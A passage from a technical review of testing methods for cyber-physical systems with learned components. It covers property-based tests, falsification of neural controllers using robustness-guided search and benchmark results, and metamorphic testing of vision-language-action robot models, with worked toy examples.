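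*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 40 ordinary Python libraries with 365 seeded faults. The models could see the faulty library and its correct documentation, and a test counted only if it failed on the faulty version and passed once the fault was removed. Models prompted to write Hypothesis tests found 42% to 83% of the faults. This suggests that a model with good documentation can often avoid copying a fault from the code into its tests.

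The rate may be lower for cyber-physical systems, because Jing and colleagues excluded faults that appear only when a test mocks the environment, and mocks were the most common obstacle for ChekProp.

Naziri and colleagues looked for real faults with a tool that lets a coding agent write and run Hypothesis tests. They used it on ten established programs, including databases, compilers and the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and JAX. They filed 180 bug reports, and developers had confirmed 65 previously unreported bugs by the time of publication. None of the programs was a cyber-physical system. They also found that a documented property is hard to test if the program doesn't expose the relevant behaviour, which is probably true of cyber-physical systems too. For instance, a robot's software may report that the gripper has closed without reporting whether it is holding anything.

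### Robots, drones and learned controllers

Property-based testing of robots is older than ChekProp. Santos, Cunha and Macedo (2018) presented a first approach to generating property-based tests for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes how the HAROS framework translates properties of ROS software into Hypothesis tests. Engineers still write the properties, in a special language rather than Python.

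Other generators create entire environments for a simulated robot. The survey describes an agricultural robot that drove through randomly generated crop fields while an oracle checked a general rule. These tests exposed navigation failures. In *Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation*, Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated robot that handles objects on a table. They argue that such tests become more important as robots use learned methods, which often lack guarantees for new situations.

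Language models now write tests for drones and learned controllers, though not always property-based ones. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), one agent suggests a possible logic flaw in an open-source drone autopilot, and another writes a test for that flaw and runs it in a simulator. The test can upload a mission, set a no-fly zone or change a parameter, as a human operator could. Each test targets one suspected flaw instead of checking a rule over many generated inputs. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes an agent that creates difficult scenarios for a robot controller trained in simulation.

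Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, tested complete driving systems with learned components. They used GPT-4 to help turn the rules in a Texas traffic handbook into scenarios for the simulator CARLA, each with a road, other road users and an oracle. One learned driving model, MMFN, failed to stop at a stop sign, and another, LAV, did not respond to a pedestrian crossing the road. Autoware hit the vehicle in front. Because the rules came from the handbook and not from the systems' code, the tests could not copy the systems' faults. The paper doesn't report failure rates or how many scenarios were invalid.

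A learned component makes it harder to take properties from the code. A language model can read a temperature limit in the code, even a mistyped one, but it cannot tell from thousands of weights how a trained network will steer. It has to take the properties from the description or infer them from the training code, where a faulty reward could mislead it.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) gives example properties for a small neural network that controls a gliding drone. The drone should follow a straight line through the air. If it is far above the line, the network must pitch it down. If it is just above the line but moving fast and pitching down quickly, the network must pitch it up. Researchers wrote these rules, and training can include them as additional goals. The evaluation measures how often the network satisfies them on random inputs and on inputs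 chosen to provoke violations. Like the tests of steering networks on recorded images, both measures check single outputs, so they cannot show whether the drone stays on its line during a flight.

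## Searching for inputs that make a neural controller break its specification

Falsification is property-based testing of a controller over complete runs, in which the generator uses the result of each run to choose the next input. The falsifier simulates the system on one input, computes the STL robustness of the run, and then tries an input that should give a lower value. The search ends at the first negative value or after a set number of simulations.

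Write $u$ for an input signal and $M(u)$ for the signals that the system produces in response. The search problem is

$$\min_u \; \rho(\varphi, M(u))$$

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu et al., 2022) describes the classic algorithm for this search as hill climbing. It tries random inputs, then proposes new ones based on the robustness of the earlier ones. It needs only the simulation's inputs and outputs, so it also works with a neural controller.

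### Turning a signal into a few numbers

An input such as the position of a throttle pedal is a curve over time, and there are infinitely many curves. Falsifiers usually describe a curve by its values at a few moments, called control points, and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which seven numbers describe the throttle of a simulated car over 50 seconds and three describe the brake, so the search has ten dimensions. The property being tested is that the car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds.

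Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a robustness of −0.21.

### Four steps on the braking car

In the toy car, let two numbers describe each input. They are the car's speed, from 10 to 19 m/s, and the glare from a low sun, from 0 to 100%. As before, the car brakes once the network's estimate falls below 25 m, here at 8 m/s². Suppose that glare makes the network overestimate the distance by up to 2 m, in proportion to its strength. If $e$ is this error and $v$ the speed, the robustness of the 2 m rule is

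$$\rho = \left(25 - e - \frac{v^2}{16}\right) - 2$$

The falsifier doesn't know this formula and sees only the result of each run:

| Run | Speed | Glare | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 m/s | 20% | 12.35 m | +10.35 |
| 2 | 18 m/s | 20% | 4.35 m | +2.35 |
| 3 | 18 m/s | 0% | 4.75 m | +2.75 |
| 4 | 19 m/s | 80% | 0.84 m | −1.16 |

The higher speed in run 2 lowered the robustness considerably, so the falsifier keeps it. Removing the glare in run 3 raised the robustness slightly, which suggests that more glare would lower it. Run 4 increases both speed and glare and breaks the rule. With a perfect network, the robustness would still be +0.44 at 19 m/s, so the violation depends on both the network's error and the speed. About 3% of combinations of speed and glare break the rule, so random testing would need about 35 runs on average to find one.

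### A benchmark of learned controllers from 2022

Song and colleagues built a public benchmark because few AI-enabled systems were available for such tests. They collected nine Simulink systems from seven domains: driving assistance, chemical reactors, aerospace, powertrains, power grids, thermal systems and water storage. Each system came with a traditional controller. Five of these controllers used model predictive control, which simulates the near future and picks the best command. The other four used PID control or a related method, which reacts to the size and history of the error. The researchers then used several deep reinforcement learning algorithms to train replacement controllers.

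Song and colleagues first ran every controller on 100 random inputs. On the hard safety rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, the traditional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones in seven of the nine systems. In the steam condenser and the water tank, the PID controllers overshot their limits and the learned controllers didn't. The learned controllers did worse on automatic parking and the wind turbine, and Song and colleagues suggest that learned controllers struggle to balance several requirements or outputs.

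The falsification experiment used two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search algorithms each. Every search had 30 trials of up to 300 simulations. The table shows how many trials found a violation of the hard safety rule for selected controllers. The abbreviations in brackets stand for training algorithms.

| Controller | Breach, Nelder-Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
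|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, learned (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, traditional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Wind turbine, learned (PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No algorithm was best everywhere. Together, the algorithms found violations in eight of the benchmark's nine traditional controllers but only 11 of its 23 learned ones. Three of those 11, two for parking and one for landing a rocket, failed in the first simulation of every trial, so finding their failures required no guided search.

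A falsifier may find no violation because its search is weak or because the controller is safe. No search found a violation in the learned controllers for the steam condenser and the water tank, which had also kept within their limits on the random inputs, with steadier output than the PID controllers. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsifiers are not effective enough for AI-enabled systems. They may be right, but the benchmark doesn't include a count of the violations that exist, so its results can't distinguish a weak search from a safe controller. Controllers with known seeded faults would allow a fairer comparison.

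Combining the two kinds of controller gave mixed results. The researchers tried three methods on four systems: picking a controller at random, averaging the two commands, and switching according to the situation. They recommend switching by situation, which did best in most cases on their performance measures. In the chemical reactor, however, the best search found a violation by the situation-based hybrid in 11 of 30 trials and by the averaged one in a single trial, though no search found any by the three learned controllers alone. The timing of the random switching mattered even more. The falsifiers found no violation when the reactor's program picked a controller every 0.1 seconds, but one search found a violation in all 30 trials when the program picked every second.

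### Neuron activity as a guide

Hill climbing can lead away from a violation. Suppose the toy car never exceeds 17 m/s. The network's error grows slowly with the glare, so a search that starts at 60% glare and follows the falling robustness moves toward full glare, where the robustness is still +2.9. It never tries the band between 30% and 35% glare, where the network confuses the van's white doors with the sky and overestimates the distance by 8 m, which gives a robustness of −3.1.

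Robustness can also be flat. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe rules about a car's gears, where robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears are whole numbers. Small changes to the throttle then don't change the robustness, so the falsifier has no indication of which way to search.

*FalsifAI* (2023, first online July 2022) uses neuron coverage as well as robustness to guide the search for failures in neural controllers. It argues that robustness depends only on the system's output and doesn't show whether the search has explored the network's behavior over time. It proposes eight coverage criteria based on whether a neuron is active at a given time in a run, whether it stays active for a given duration, and how its activity changes from one moment to the next.

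Two invented runs show why time matters. The numbers are one neuron's activity at five successive steps, and the neuron counts as active above 0.5.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The neuron is active three times in each run, so counting activations doesn't distinguish the runs. But it is active for three steps in a row only in run B, and run A has twice as many large changes. In a steering controller, run A's pattern might go with rapid corrections left and right, and run B's with one long turn.

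*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the search as two loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of inputs and prioritizes those that increase coverage. The inner loop takes an input from the queue and tries its neighbours to lower the robustness. An input at 32% glare that activates neurons in a new way could therefore get its own local search, even if its robustness looked unpromising at first. The researchers evaluated the method on three typical control tasks.

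Coverage only determines where to search, so the method helps if violations tend to occur where the network's activity is unusual. It also requires access to the neurons, which a tester may not have if another company supplied the controller.

### Splitting the search between the car and the image network

The glare in the toy example is a single number, but a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values with 256 levels each. No falsifier can search that space directly. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, split the problem into two parts. Their example is an emergency-braking system in which a neural network decides whether an image shows an obstacle, and the car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle.

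A falsifier, here Breach, first analyses the car without the network, once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. The inputs for which the two analyses disagree form the region of uncertainty, where the network's output can determine whether the car violates its specification.

In the toy car, suppose each run lasts 5 seconds and starts 60 m from the van. With a perfect network, the car keeps the 2 m rule at any speed up to 19.2 m/s. With a network that never reports the van, the car doesn't brake and covers $5v$ metres, so it keeps the rule only if

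$$60 - 5v > 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad v < 11.6 \text{ m/s}$$

Below 11.6 m/s, the car stays safe during the run even if the network never detects the van. Above 19.2 m/s, it breaks the rule even with a perfect network, so the fault lies in the controller or the brakes. Only images from runs between these speeds are worth examining.

A second program examines the network alone. It describes the relevant images by a few features, such as the obstacle's position and the scene's brightness, and samples these features systematically to find images that the network misclassifies. It passes those images back to the falsifier, which checks whether such an error would make the whole car break the rule. If not, the falsifier revises the region and the two programs repeat the process. The method therefore ignores the many misclassifications that don't affect the car's safety.

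A classifier that is always wrong is a natural worst case for emergency braking, because missing the obstacle throughout is worse than missing it briefly. It may not be the worst case for other systems. For example, a car crossing a junction may be in more danger if it detects an approaching lorry late and stops halfway than if it never detects the lorry and drives on.

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to two well-known image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, and later to a braking system in the Udacity simulator.

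### Bigger diagrams or better controllers

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked whether learned controllers are harder to test because they make the system more complex. They compared Simulink diagrams of eight systems, each in one version with a traditional controller and another with a learned one. The models came from earlier research, including the benchmark of Song and colleagues. They counted the blocks that contribute to control and those blocks' connections, leaving out blocks such as displays.

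| Average per system | Traditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant blocks | 116.5 | 141.5 |
| Relevant connections | 274 | 312 |
| Levels of nesting | 6.4 | 7.8 |

The learned versions used more blocks for logic and discrete-time processing, and slightly fewer for continuous signals. Yusuf and Gaaloul report 25.7% more blocks and 20.5% more connections. They calculated each system's difference as a percentage of the midpoint between its two counts, then averaged the results across the eight systems. The average counts in the table differ by 21% for blocks and 14% for connections. Two systems showed the opposite pattern, and the learned lane-keeping assistant had 86 relevant blocks, compared with 219 in the traditional one.

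They then ran S-TaLiRo on three of the systems, with eight requirements in all. The tool found violations of seven requirements with the traditional controllers and five with the learned ones, although a table in the paper gives eight and six. On average, 26 of 30 trials succeeded against the traditional controllers and 18 against the learned ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute the difference to the added complexity.

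Their data can't show this, because in all three systems the learned version was also the larger one. The chemical reactor is more informative because its learned version is smaller. In 2022, no search broke its learned controllers, while all four searches broke the traditional one in at least 28 of 30 trials. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which controllers the searches break. A block count is also a poor measure of the network itself, because the network's weights don't appear as separate blocks.

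### Neural controllers in the tool competitions

Falsifiers compete every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for tools that test and verify such systems. Its benchmarks include a neural network that holds a levitating magnet at a required position and a recurrent network that controls a steam condenser. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, with the best results from 2025. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs.

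| Requirement | Best tool of 2025 (FReaK) | LLM-Falsifier | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles after each change | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Magnet, variant of the above | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet, three conditions combined | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Condenser pressure stays in range | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

FReaK fits a simpler mathematical model to simulated runs and calculates which inputs should bring that model closest to a violation. LLM-Falsifier asks a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, for the next input. The prompt contains the property, the signal names and the results of up to ten earlier runs, including when robustness was lowest. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements, mostly for systems whose signals have descriptive names such as "throttle" and "speed".

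It did worse than random inputs on the first magnet requirement. Its budget was 100 simulations, against 1,500 for the other tools, but the smaller budget doesn't explain the result, because a random search that needs 38.6 simulations on average would succeed within 100 about nine times out of ten.

It may have succeeded on the combined requirement because language models probably try a violating input by default, such as the highest allowed value at every control point. A smaller language model also broke that requirement at the first attempt in every run, even when the prompt named neither the signals nor the property. The 2026 competition report offers some support, since another tool's hand-written guidance for this requirement is to keep the reference position high.

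FReaK, the best tool on all four neural requirements in 2025, did not take part in 2026 (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). CRLFal, which entered for the first time in 2026, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the input step by step during the simulation. The agent receives a reward whenever the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so it doesn't have to wait for a score at the end of the run.

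The tools also differ in how much information about the system they are given in advance. ATheNA combines robustness with goals that its users wrote by hand after reverse-engineering each model. For the first magnet requirement, these goals make up 80% of the score that guides the search. Its results are useful for showing what the tool can do with an engineer who has studied the system, but they are not comparable with those of a fully automatic search.

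### When the search finds nothing

A failed search does not prove that the controller is safe, only that the falsifier found no violation within its budget. On the learned fuel controller in the 2022 table, S-TaLiRo's two algorithms used up to 18,000 simulations without finding a violation. Breach, with the Nelder-Mead algorithm, found one in every trial after about seven simulations.

Random testing at least allows a statement about probability. If a share $p$ of all inputs violates the property, the chance that $n$ independent random runs all pass is

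$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is 5%. An engineer who sees 300 passes can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the generator's inputs cause a violation. The ten random searches on the steam condenser used up to 15,000 simulations, which would put the share below about 0.02%. Yet FReaK found a violation in every run, so a suitable search can easily find violations that are very rare among random inputs.

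The formula doesn't apply to a guided search, because each input depends on the earlier ones. Some falsifiers in the competition can produce probabilistic guarantees by other means. Verification tools try to prove that no run in a stated range breaks the property. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for verifying neural controllers in a feedback loop, which Sasaki (2026) describes. Dreossi and colleagues say one cannot expect such a proof for the systems they study, some of which contain components that the tester can't inspect.

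### Unrealistic inputs and badly chosen properties

A falsifier searches all the inputs that its settings allow, including ones that would never occur. For example, the transmission benchmark in ARCH-COMP lets the driver press the throttle and the brake fully at the same time. Competitors must submit their inputs, and an organiser checks that each one breaks the requirement, but this check doesn't show that the input is plausible. An input generator with many control points could make the toy car's sun flash on and off ten times a second, while one with few might be unable to represent a short shadow from a bridge.

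Limits on how fast an input may change remove some of these cases, and shrinking helps with others. The counterexample in run 4 has 80% glare, which an engineer might dismiss as too extreme. Reducing the glare step by step at the same speed shows that the car breaks the rule from about 22% upwards, which is a normal level of glare on a sunny evening.

The property can be at fault too. One requirement in the 2022 benchmark is that the error always be exactly zero. No real controller meets it, so Song and colleagues used it only to measure how large the errors were. They also required some systems to reach a minimum speed at some point, to rule out controllers that stay safe by standing still.

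Thresholds have a large effect. For the fuel controller, Song and colleagues allowed the mixture of air and fuel to deviate from its target by 20%, while two of the ARCH-COMP requirements allow 0.7%, over a different period. For the steam condenser, Song and colleagues allowed the pressure to be up to 0.5 above or below its target, a band 1.0 wide. Yusuf and Gaaloul used the competition's requirement, with a band from 87 to 87.5. Both studies ran S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing and the same budget on controllers trained with the same three algorithms:

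| Training algorithm | Violations found, wider band (2022) | Violations found, narrower band (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| PPO | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| A2C | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The narrower band is the most likely reason for the difference, though the studies may also have used different input ranges. These controllers seem impossible to break with the wider band but fail in most trials with the narrower one. The right band depends on how much pressure variation the condenser can tolerate, which a falsifier cannot determine.

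## Testing instruction-following robots without a known correct answer

A falsifier searches for inputs that violate a property, and somebody has to write that property for each task. This becomes impractical when a robot accepts any typed instruction. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that turn a written instruction and camera images into robot movements. Given the instruction "pick the apple", for example, the network sends commands to the arm until the run ends.

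At each step, a VLA model receives the instruction, the current images and the robot's own position. It returns an action chunk, a short series of commands. In most models, a command has seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. A single network handles perception, planning and control, so a tester has no messages between modules to alter.

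### What the final state hides

Benchmarks usually judge a run by its final state. In the simulator SimplerEnv, a robot passes the "pick up" task if it lifts the right object by at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had two engineers grade 908 runs that had passed such checks, with a third to settle disagreements. A low grade for picking up meant long delays, several drops or repeated failed attempts. Each model had 500 tries at this task:

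| Model | Passed | High quality | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| π0 | 161 | 51 | 26 | 84 |
| SpatialVLA | 191 | 132 | 31 | 28 |

π0's success rate comes close to SpatialVLA's, but π0 has fewer than half as many high-quality runs. The engineers graded 307 of the 908 runs (34%) across all four tasks as low quality.

The engineers found another 79 runs that should not have passed, for instance because the object was already at its destination when the simulation began. When the task was to put one object in or on another, OpenVLA had 15 genuine successes and 23 of these false passes.

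The researchers then tried to predict the grades from the motion of a single run, similar to the way driving quality is measured for cars. Unsteady gripper velocity was the most consistent sign of poor quality. On pick-up tasks, its correlation with the grades was between 0.56 and 0.70, but it was only 0.07 for OpenVLA's runs on the task of moving one object near another. None of the measures adequately captured whether the object ended up in the right orientation, which matters for objects such as an open bottle.

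### A check for every instruction

Checks on the final state are also laborious to write because each depends on the instruction and the scene. One benchmark stores them in specification files, and another uses Python code. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate finer-grained checks automatically. It splits "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door. Each step has a reusable check, such as whether the door is open.

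MANGO detects about as many failures as the hand-written checks and also locates the step that went wrong. This can help with a case the researchers had seen in earlier tests, where a robot dropped an object beside the cabinet door and then pushed it inside by closing the door. But each check still tests a single state, so MANGO can miss a collision that happens between two correct states.

Another option is to have a model that understands images judge a video of the run. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VISOR* with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 simulated runs, half of them failures. When the task was to move one object near another, GPT recognised only 25% of the successes. Gemini recognised 73%, but its precision of 0.56 implies that it also passed about 57% of the failures. Both models gave verdicts with almost complete confidence even when they were wrong,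 and were poor at grading the quality of a run.

### A property over two runs

A metamorphic relation avoids the need for a correct answer by comparing two runs. Squaring −3 and squaring 3 must give the same result, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 9. In general, if $T$ changes the input in a known way and $R$ is the expected relation between the outputs, the property is

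$$\forall x:\; R\big(f(x),\, f(T(x))\big)$$

The run on $x$ is the source test, and the run on $T(x)$ is the follow-up test.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to three steering networks from a Udacity competition. The tool adds rain or fog to a road image, changes its brightness or rotates it slightly. The steering angle should then stay nearly the same. Requiring identical angles would cause many false alarms, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore uses a looser rule:

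$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human-labelled angle for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the changed image, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The looser rule loses part of the method's advantage because it requires a labelled angle for every image.

The choice of $\lambda$ largely determines the result. In rain, the rule reports 6,133 errors with $\lambda = 1$, 741 with $\lambda = 5$, and 63 with $\lambda = 10$. Even 5 is a generous value. On a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, the network Chauffeur had a mean squared error of 0.06, so $\lambda = 5$ allows an error of $\sqrt{5 \times 0.06} \approx 0.55$, or about 14 degrees.

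At that setting, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. The researchers inspected them by hand and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. One network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the errors on foggy images. The tests also used recorded images rather than a moving car.

### Five relations for a robot arm

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026), the output is the whole path of the gripper. The researchers define two patterns. Under trajectory consistency, a harmless change to the input should leave the path nearly the same. Under trajectory variation, a meaningful change should alter it in a predictable way. Three relations follow from trajectory consistency and two from trajectory variation:

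| Relation | Change to the input | Expected distance $d$ between the paths |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Pick the apple" becomes "Grab the apple" | $d \le \delta$ |
| Extra object | An irrelevant object appears in the scene | $d \le \delta$ |
| Brightness | The light becomes slightly brighter or darker | $d \le \delta$ |
| Negation | "Pick the apple" becomes "Don't pick the apple" | $d \ge \delta$ |
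| Relocation | The target object moves by $\Delta p$ | $\alpha\|\Delta p\| \le d \le \beta\|\Delta p\|$ |

The distance $d$ is the Fréchet distance. A common way to picture it is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Each may change speed or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end:

$$d_F(A, B) = \min_{a,\,b}\; \max_t \; \|A(a(t)) - B(b(t))\|$$

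where $a$ and $b$ describe how the two walkers advance.

Valle and colleagues set the threshold $\delta$ to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m, which are roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. For the three consistency relations, 0.1 m is the strictest threshold. For negation, 0.3 m is the strictest, because it is harder to change a path by 0.3 m than by 0.1 m.

### A mug beside the apple

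This invented example uses the extra-object relation. In the source test, the gripper moves 40 cm in a straight line to an apple. The tester then adds a mug 10 cm to one side of the apple, the distance Valle and colleagues used, and runs the same instruction again.

| Follow-up run | Distance | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same path, with a ten-second pause | 0 cm | holds | holds | holds |
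| Straight to the mug instead of the apple | 10 cm | holds | holds | holds |
| Detour of 15 cm around the mug, then the apple | 15 cm | violated | holds | holds |
| Swing of 35 cm to one side, then the apple | 35 cm | violated | violated | violated |

The pause has no effect because the Fréchet distance ignores timing. With a threshold of 0.1 m, reaching for the wrong object also satisfies the relation, since the two paths end only 10 cm apart, but a careful detour to the right object violates it. A check on the final state would reject the wrong object and accept the detour.

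Relocation works better in this setting. Suppose the apple moves by 20 cm, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$, so the distance between the robot's two paths must be between 10 and 30 cm. Straight paths from the same start to the old and new positions are 20 cm apart, which satisfies the relation. If the robot still reaches for the old position, the distance is 0, which violates it. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are invented, and the study does not give its own.

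### Results for five models

The experiment tested OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1. A simulated Google robot picked up objects and moved them near others, and a simulated WidowX arm put objects in or on others. Valle and colleagues used only source tests that passed the check on the final state, because starting from failures could inflate the number of failures detected. This left 1,864 source tests, ranging from 116 for OpenVLA to 728 for EO-1. Each source test had one follow-up per relation, which gave 9,320 pairs.

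The check on the final state also ran on every follow-up. The table shows how its failures overlapped with violations of the relations:

| Threshold | Task failure only | Violation only | Both | Pairs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 25% |

(The paper prints 8,882 instead of 882, but only 882 fits its stated total of 5,177.)

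In every row, the task failures add up to 4,295, or 46% of the follow-ups, so small changes often led to failure on tasks that the robots had just completed. At 0.2 m, the relations detected 59% of these failures. The follow-up failed in 56% of the pairs with a violation and 37% of those without one, so a violation is a modest warning that the task will fail.

The negated instructions make these figures harder to interpret. A robot that obeys "Don't pick the apple" fails a check for whether it is holding the apple. Valle and colleagues do not mention reversing the check for these runs. If they left it unchanged, some of the 4,295 failures are runs in which the robot correctly obeyed.

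The extra object caused the most violations. At 0.1 m, it had the highest rate in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were SpatialVLA when picking up objects and EO-1 when moving them. At 0.3 m, it had the highest rate in 14 combinations. Negation had the highest rate for EO-1 on two tasks and for π0 and SpatialVLA on one each, and brightness did for OpenVLA when putting one object into another. At the middle threshold, synonyms and brightness had lower rates than the extra object and negation.

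Two experts watched paired videos of 192 failures and described the causes, which the researchers sorted into three groups: manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning. Failures detected only by the final-state check mostly involved planning and reasoning, such as unfinished tasks or steps in the wrong order. The relations revealed more motion and manipulation problems, including collisions, inefficient paths and unsteady control.

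### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Valle and colleagues did not measure a false-alarm rate, though they tuned the thresholds with domain experts, who inspected differences between trajectories. The experts who watched the 192 failures explained why the model had failed, not whether it had. The paper treats a violation only as a sign of a potential fault.

The number of violations is weak evidence of how good the robots are, because the thresholds were percentiles of the distances. About 80% of the distances exceed a threshold at the 20th percentile, however good or bad the robots are. Thresholds at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles would give violation rates of about 80%, 50% and 20%, and the observed rates were 77%, 48% and 25%. Differences between relations and the overlap between violations and task failures are more informative.

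Repeating each source test unchanged would show how much of the distance is random. In the 2025 study, π0 gave different commands for identical inputs, while OpenVLA always gave the same ones. If π0's paths differ by 12 cm between two identical runs, a test with a 10 cm threshold will report a false violation. A tester could set each model's threshold just above its natural variation.

Some violations may also be correct behaviour. A gripper can approach an apple from the left or the right, and the two paths may be more than 10 cm apart. The extra object makes this likely because it stood 10 cm from the target, while the scenes in the 2025 study kept objects at least 15 cm apart to prevent overlap. A different approach may be sensible in such a narrow gap, so the relation with the most violations may also have the most false alarms.

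### Models that are wrong in both runs

A consistency relation holds even when a robot makes the same mistake in both tests. For example, a broken arm that never moves satisfies the synonym, extra-object and brightness relations. The experiment excluded such cases by checking the final state of the source tests, so the method still relied on a task-specific oracle.

The filter did not remove clumsy runs. The numbers of source tests for OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA (116, 386 and 406) exactly match the numbers of successes that the engineers had graded in 2025, so the source tests almost certainly came from the same scenes. About a third of those successes were low quality. If the robot repeats a poor path in the follow-up, the consistency relations still hold.

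A model that ignores its instruction is hard to notice because it seems robust to rewording. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) uses language models to rewrite the instructions of an existing robot benchmark. One version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" adds a remark about turning on the burner, and another describes the plate as a flat surface for holding food. According to *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), such changes lowered the scores of ten models by 14 to 50 points, and much of the apparent robustness came from models that ignored the instruction.

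*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replaces nouns in the instruction or substitutes a random sentence for the whole instruction, then measures success on the original task. A model that relies on its instruction should do much worse. Random sentences reduced success in all four models tested, while replacing nouns generally had a smaller effect that varied by task. On tasks where success hardly falls, the robot may be able to work out what to do from the scene alone.

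Testers should therefore combine relations that require the robot's behaviour to stay the same with relations that require it to change. A robot that ignores language passes the synonym test but picks up the apple after being told not to, which violates the negation relation. Moving the apple similarly exposes a robot that repeats a memorised movement.

A test could also compare the effect of a paraphrase with the effect of a different task, instead of using a fixed threshold. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures whether the commands produced by a paraphrase are closest to those for the right task or for another one. For example, if "grab the apple" shifts the path by 12 cm from that of "pick the apple", while "pick the orange" shifts it by 40 cm, the robot has probably understood the synonym, even though the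 relation fails at a 10 cm threshold. If "pick the orange" shifts the path by only 13 cm, the 12 cm shift is a reason for concern, because the paraphrase changes the path almost as much as a different task does.

### Generating changes and judging the relations

Other tools mutate instructions or scenes mainly to find more failures. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) generates scenes with ten operators and relies on checks of the final state. *FATE-VLA* (2026) searches for varied scenes and uses a model to predict which ones will cause failures. It increased the failure rate by up to 29.7% over random testing on four VLA models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) mutates the instructions of robots that navigate through buildings. Its mild changes stay close to an instruction that has caused trouble, while its aggressive ones lead the robot along new routes.

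All these mutations change the test and leave the robot's software unchanged. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) instead seeds faults into robot programs, at the points where they read inputs and write outputs, to judge how good the tests are. No study seems to have used faulty copies of a VLA model to judge metamorphic relations.

Such an experiment could add noise to a model's weights, or use dropout as in the UAMTERS mutants, and count how often the model violates each relation before and after the change. A single violation can't count as killing a mutant, because the original models already violate the relations in 48% of pairs at 0.2 m. The tester would have to compare the two violation rates with a statistical test, as muPRL does with success rates.

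## Whether mutation scores repeat, reflect real faults and agree with coverage

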